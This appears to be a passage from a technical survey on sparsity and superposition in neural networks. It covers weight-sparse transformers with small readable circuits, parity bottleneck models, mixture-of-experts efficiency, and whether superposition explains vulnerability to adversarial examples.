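Researchers trained weight-sparse and ordinary models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other components, that could still perform it when everything else was frozen at its average value. The circuits in the weight-sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections.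 One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and a later attention head copied that distinction to the end of the string.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. It reports success for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers, but not for the weights in ordinary transformers.

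Weight sparsity left some features graded rather than on/off. To close a list in Python, the model must detect whether that list is inside another. One circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text and stores the result as a graded value that represents nesting depth. A later attention head applies a threshold to this value, so its response is close to on/off and only nested lists trigger a double closing bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this explanation by predicting that the model would miss the second bracket in very long lists, where the average becomes diluted. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

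Weight sparsity mainly benefits the researchers who study a model. Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to be as efficient. Setting more weights to zero at a fixed model size made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, in line with the results of Kong and colleagues. Gao and colleagues still found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Some concepts remained spread over several neurons that also had other roles, and a little superposition may be useful to a network.

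### Few active units

The parity bottleneck models of Mack and colleagues, whose MLP blocks receive only sparse sums of fixed directions, restrict activity instead of weights. Storing and searching a large dictionary at every layer is normally too slow, so the researchers compute each direction from its number in the list. Every coordinate is $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$, depending on whether a certain selection of the number's binary digits contains an odd or even count of ones. (The first $m$ directions are simply the coordinate axes.) No two directions overlap by more than

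$$\frac{2}{\sqrt m} + \frac1m,$$

or about 0.045 with 2,048 dimensions. To find the active features, the model searches a hierarchy and compares the activation vector only with features that belong to an active group.

Mack and colleagues estimate that their 1.3-billion-parameter model takes 8 to 14 times as long to train as an ordinary one of similar ability. Most of the increase comes from needing 6.7 times as much training text, since each token takes only 1.2 to 2.1 times as long. Their smaller model, with about 200 million parameters, needed 9.4 times as much text as its ordinary counterpart. The relative training time may therefore shrink as models grow, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

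Only the listed features pass through the bottleneck to the MLP blocks, so researchers know that the blocks use those features. Attention does not pass through the bottleneck, so this guarantee covers only part of the model. On three standard tasks, Mack and colleagues had to edit fewer features to change the model's answer than with sparse autoencoders trained afterwards on ordinary models. Absorption almost disappeared, but the features scored lower than those of the autoencoders on automatic explanations.

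Mixture-of-experts models use sparsity to save computation. They divide a layer into many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. With 64 experts of which two are active, a layer has 32 times as many parameters as it uses on any one token. According to Krajewski and colleagues (2024), cited by Mack and colleagues, the advantage over ordinary models for the same amount of computation grows with scale. Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest case of imposed sparsity making a model more efficient. Nearly all their weights are non-zero, so they are not weight-sparse in the sense of Gao and colleagues.

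Superposition may explain why sparsity helps. Elhage and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks behave like noisy simulations of much larger sparse ones. If so, a network that is actually large and sparse could do the same work with less noise. Gao and colleagues expect that splitting a model into experts discourages computation in superposition, because the model doesn't use all its parameters at once. Shi and colleagues also report a prediction that these models should have less superposition. This explanation is plausible, but better performance alone doesn't confirm it, since additional parameters can help for other reasons, such as storing more facts.

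Rarity can even be a disadvantage for experts. A processor has to load an expert's weights from memory before using it, which is worthwhile only if enough tokens in the same batch need that expert. A feature that occurs once per batch is ideal for superposition because it rarely interferes with other features, but it is too rare to justify its own expert.

### Vulnerability to small input changes

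Superposition may also make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that cause the network to make mistakes. If features overlap, an attacker can change many irrelevant features a little so that their interference adds up in the readout of one relevant feature.

The geometry of the toy network shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that all directions have length 1 and that an attacker changes the feature values by amounts $\delta_j$ whose squares add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$. The readout of feature $i$ changes by $\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)\,\delta_j$. This is largest when the changes are proportional to the overlaps, and its square is then

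$$\varepsilon^2 \sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{D_i}.$$

A feature with its own dimension has a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, while one that shares a dimension equally with another has a squared error of $2\varepsilon^2$. A ReLU can remove part of the error, but the formula fits what Elhage and colleagues observed, which is that vulnerability tracks the number of features per dimension.

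*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) repeated that experiment and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. The correlation does not prove that superposition causes vulnerability, because the networks were trained on data of different sparsity, which changes more than superposition. The formula is a better reason to believe in a causal link in this network. Larger networks may also be vulnerable for unrelated reasons.

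*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, as would be expected if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability to adversarial inputs. The paper used sparse autoencoders to count the features in a layer. The count rises as activity spreads more evenly over the autoencoder's dictionary entries, and the layer is in superposition if the count exceeds its number of dimensions. Adversarial training reduced the count when the task was demanding for the size of the network, but could raise it when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare.

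This result rules out the simple version of the hypothesis if the measure is sound. A network with spare capacity might learn additional robust features, which would raise the count even if each feature became harder to disturb. The measure also depends on autoencoders, whose entries can split or merge as the dictionary size changes. Superposition is probably one of several sources of vulnerability, and nobody has shown how much it contributes in language models.

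### Which benefits depend on quantised features

| Benefit | Do features have to be rare? | What has to be discrete? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing more features than dimensions | Yes | Neither values nor shares |
| Loss that falls as $1/m$ | Yes | Neither values, shares nor learning |
| A power law from learning skills | Most skills are rare | The list of skills, but learning can be gradual |
| Fewer collisions with the same number of weights | No | Nothing, as far as the image tests show |
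| Long computations in superposition | Yes | Values, at least as a gap between zero and the weakest active value |
| Small, readable circuits | No | The list of features, but values can be graded |
| Skipping most of the computation | Different inputs must need different weights | The choice of experts |

The models of storage and interference assume a definite list of features because researchers built them that way. None of the experiments in this section tests whether a continuous quantity, such as the orientation of an elephant, would follow the same $1/m$ law. A plausible conjecture is that it would if the quantity takes up a few dimensions and is seldom present, since its interference with other quantities would then also depend on small overlaps.

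Splitting neurons reduces the number of features that share a neuron, while rarity reduces how often two of those features are active together. Each can partly substitute for the other, so a network should gain less from splitting the rarer its features already are.

The case for discrete values is strongest for computation in several steps, because error correction needs at least a gap between zero and the smallest active value. The nesting circuit suggests how a network can combine graded and discrete features. It keeps the depth graded while averaging it, then makes the result discrete just before choosing between one closing bracket and two.

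In mixture-of-experts models, the discreteness comes from the architecture. The router selects a whole number of experts, so a small change in the activation vector can switch a token from one expert to another and make the output jump. This jump would look like a quantised response even if every feature had graded values.
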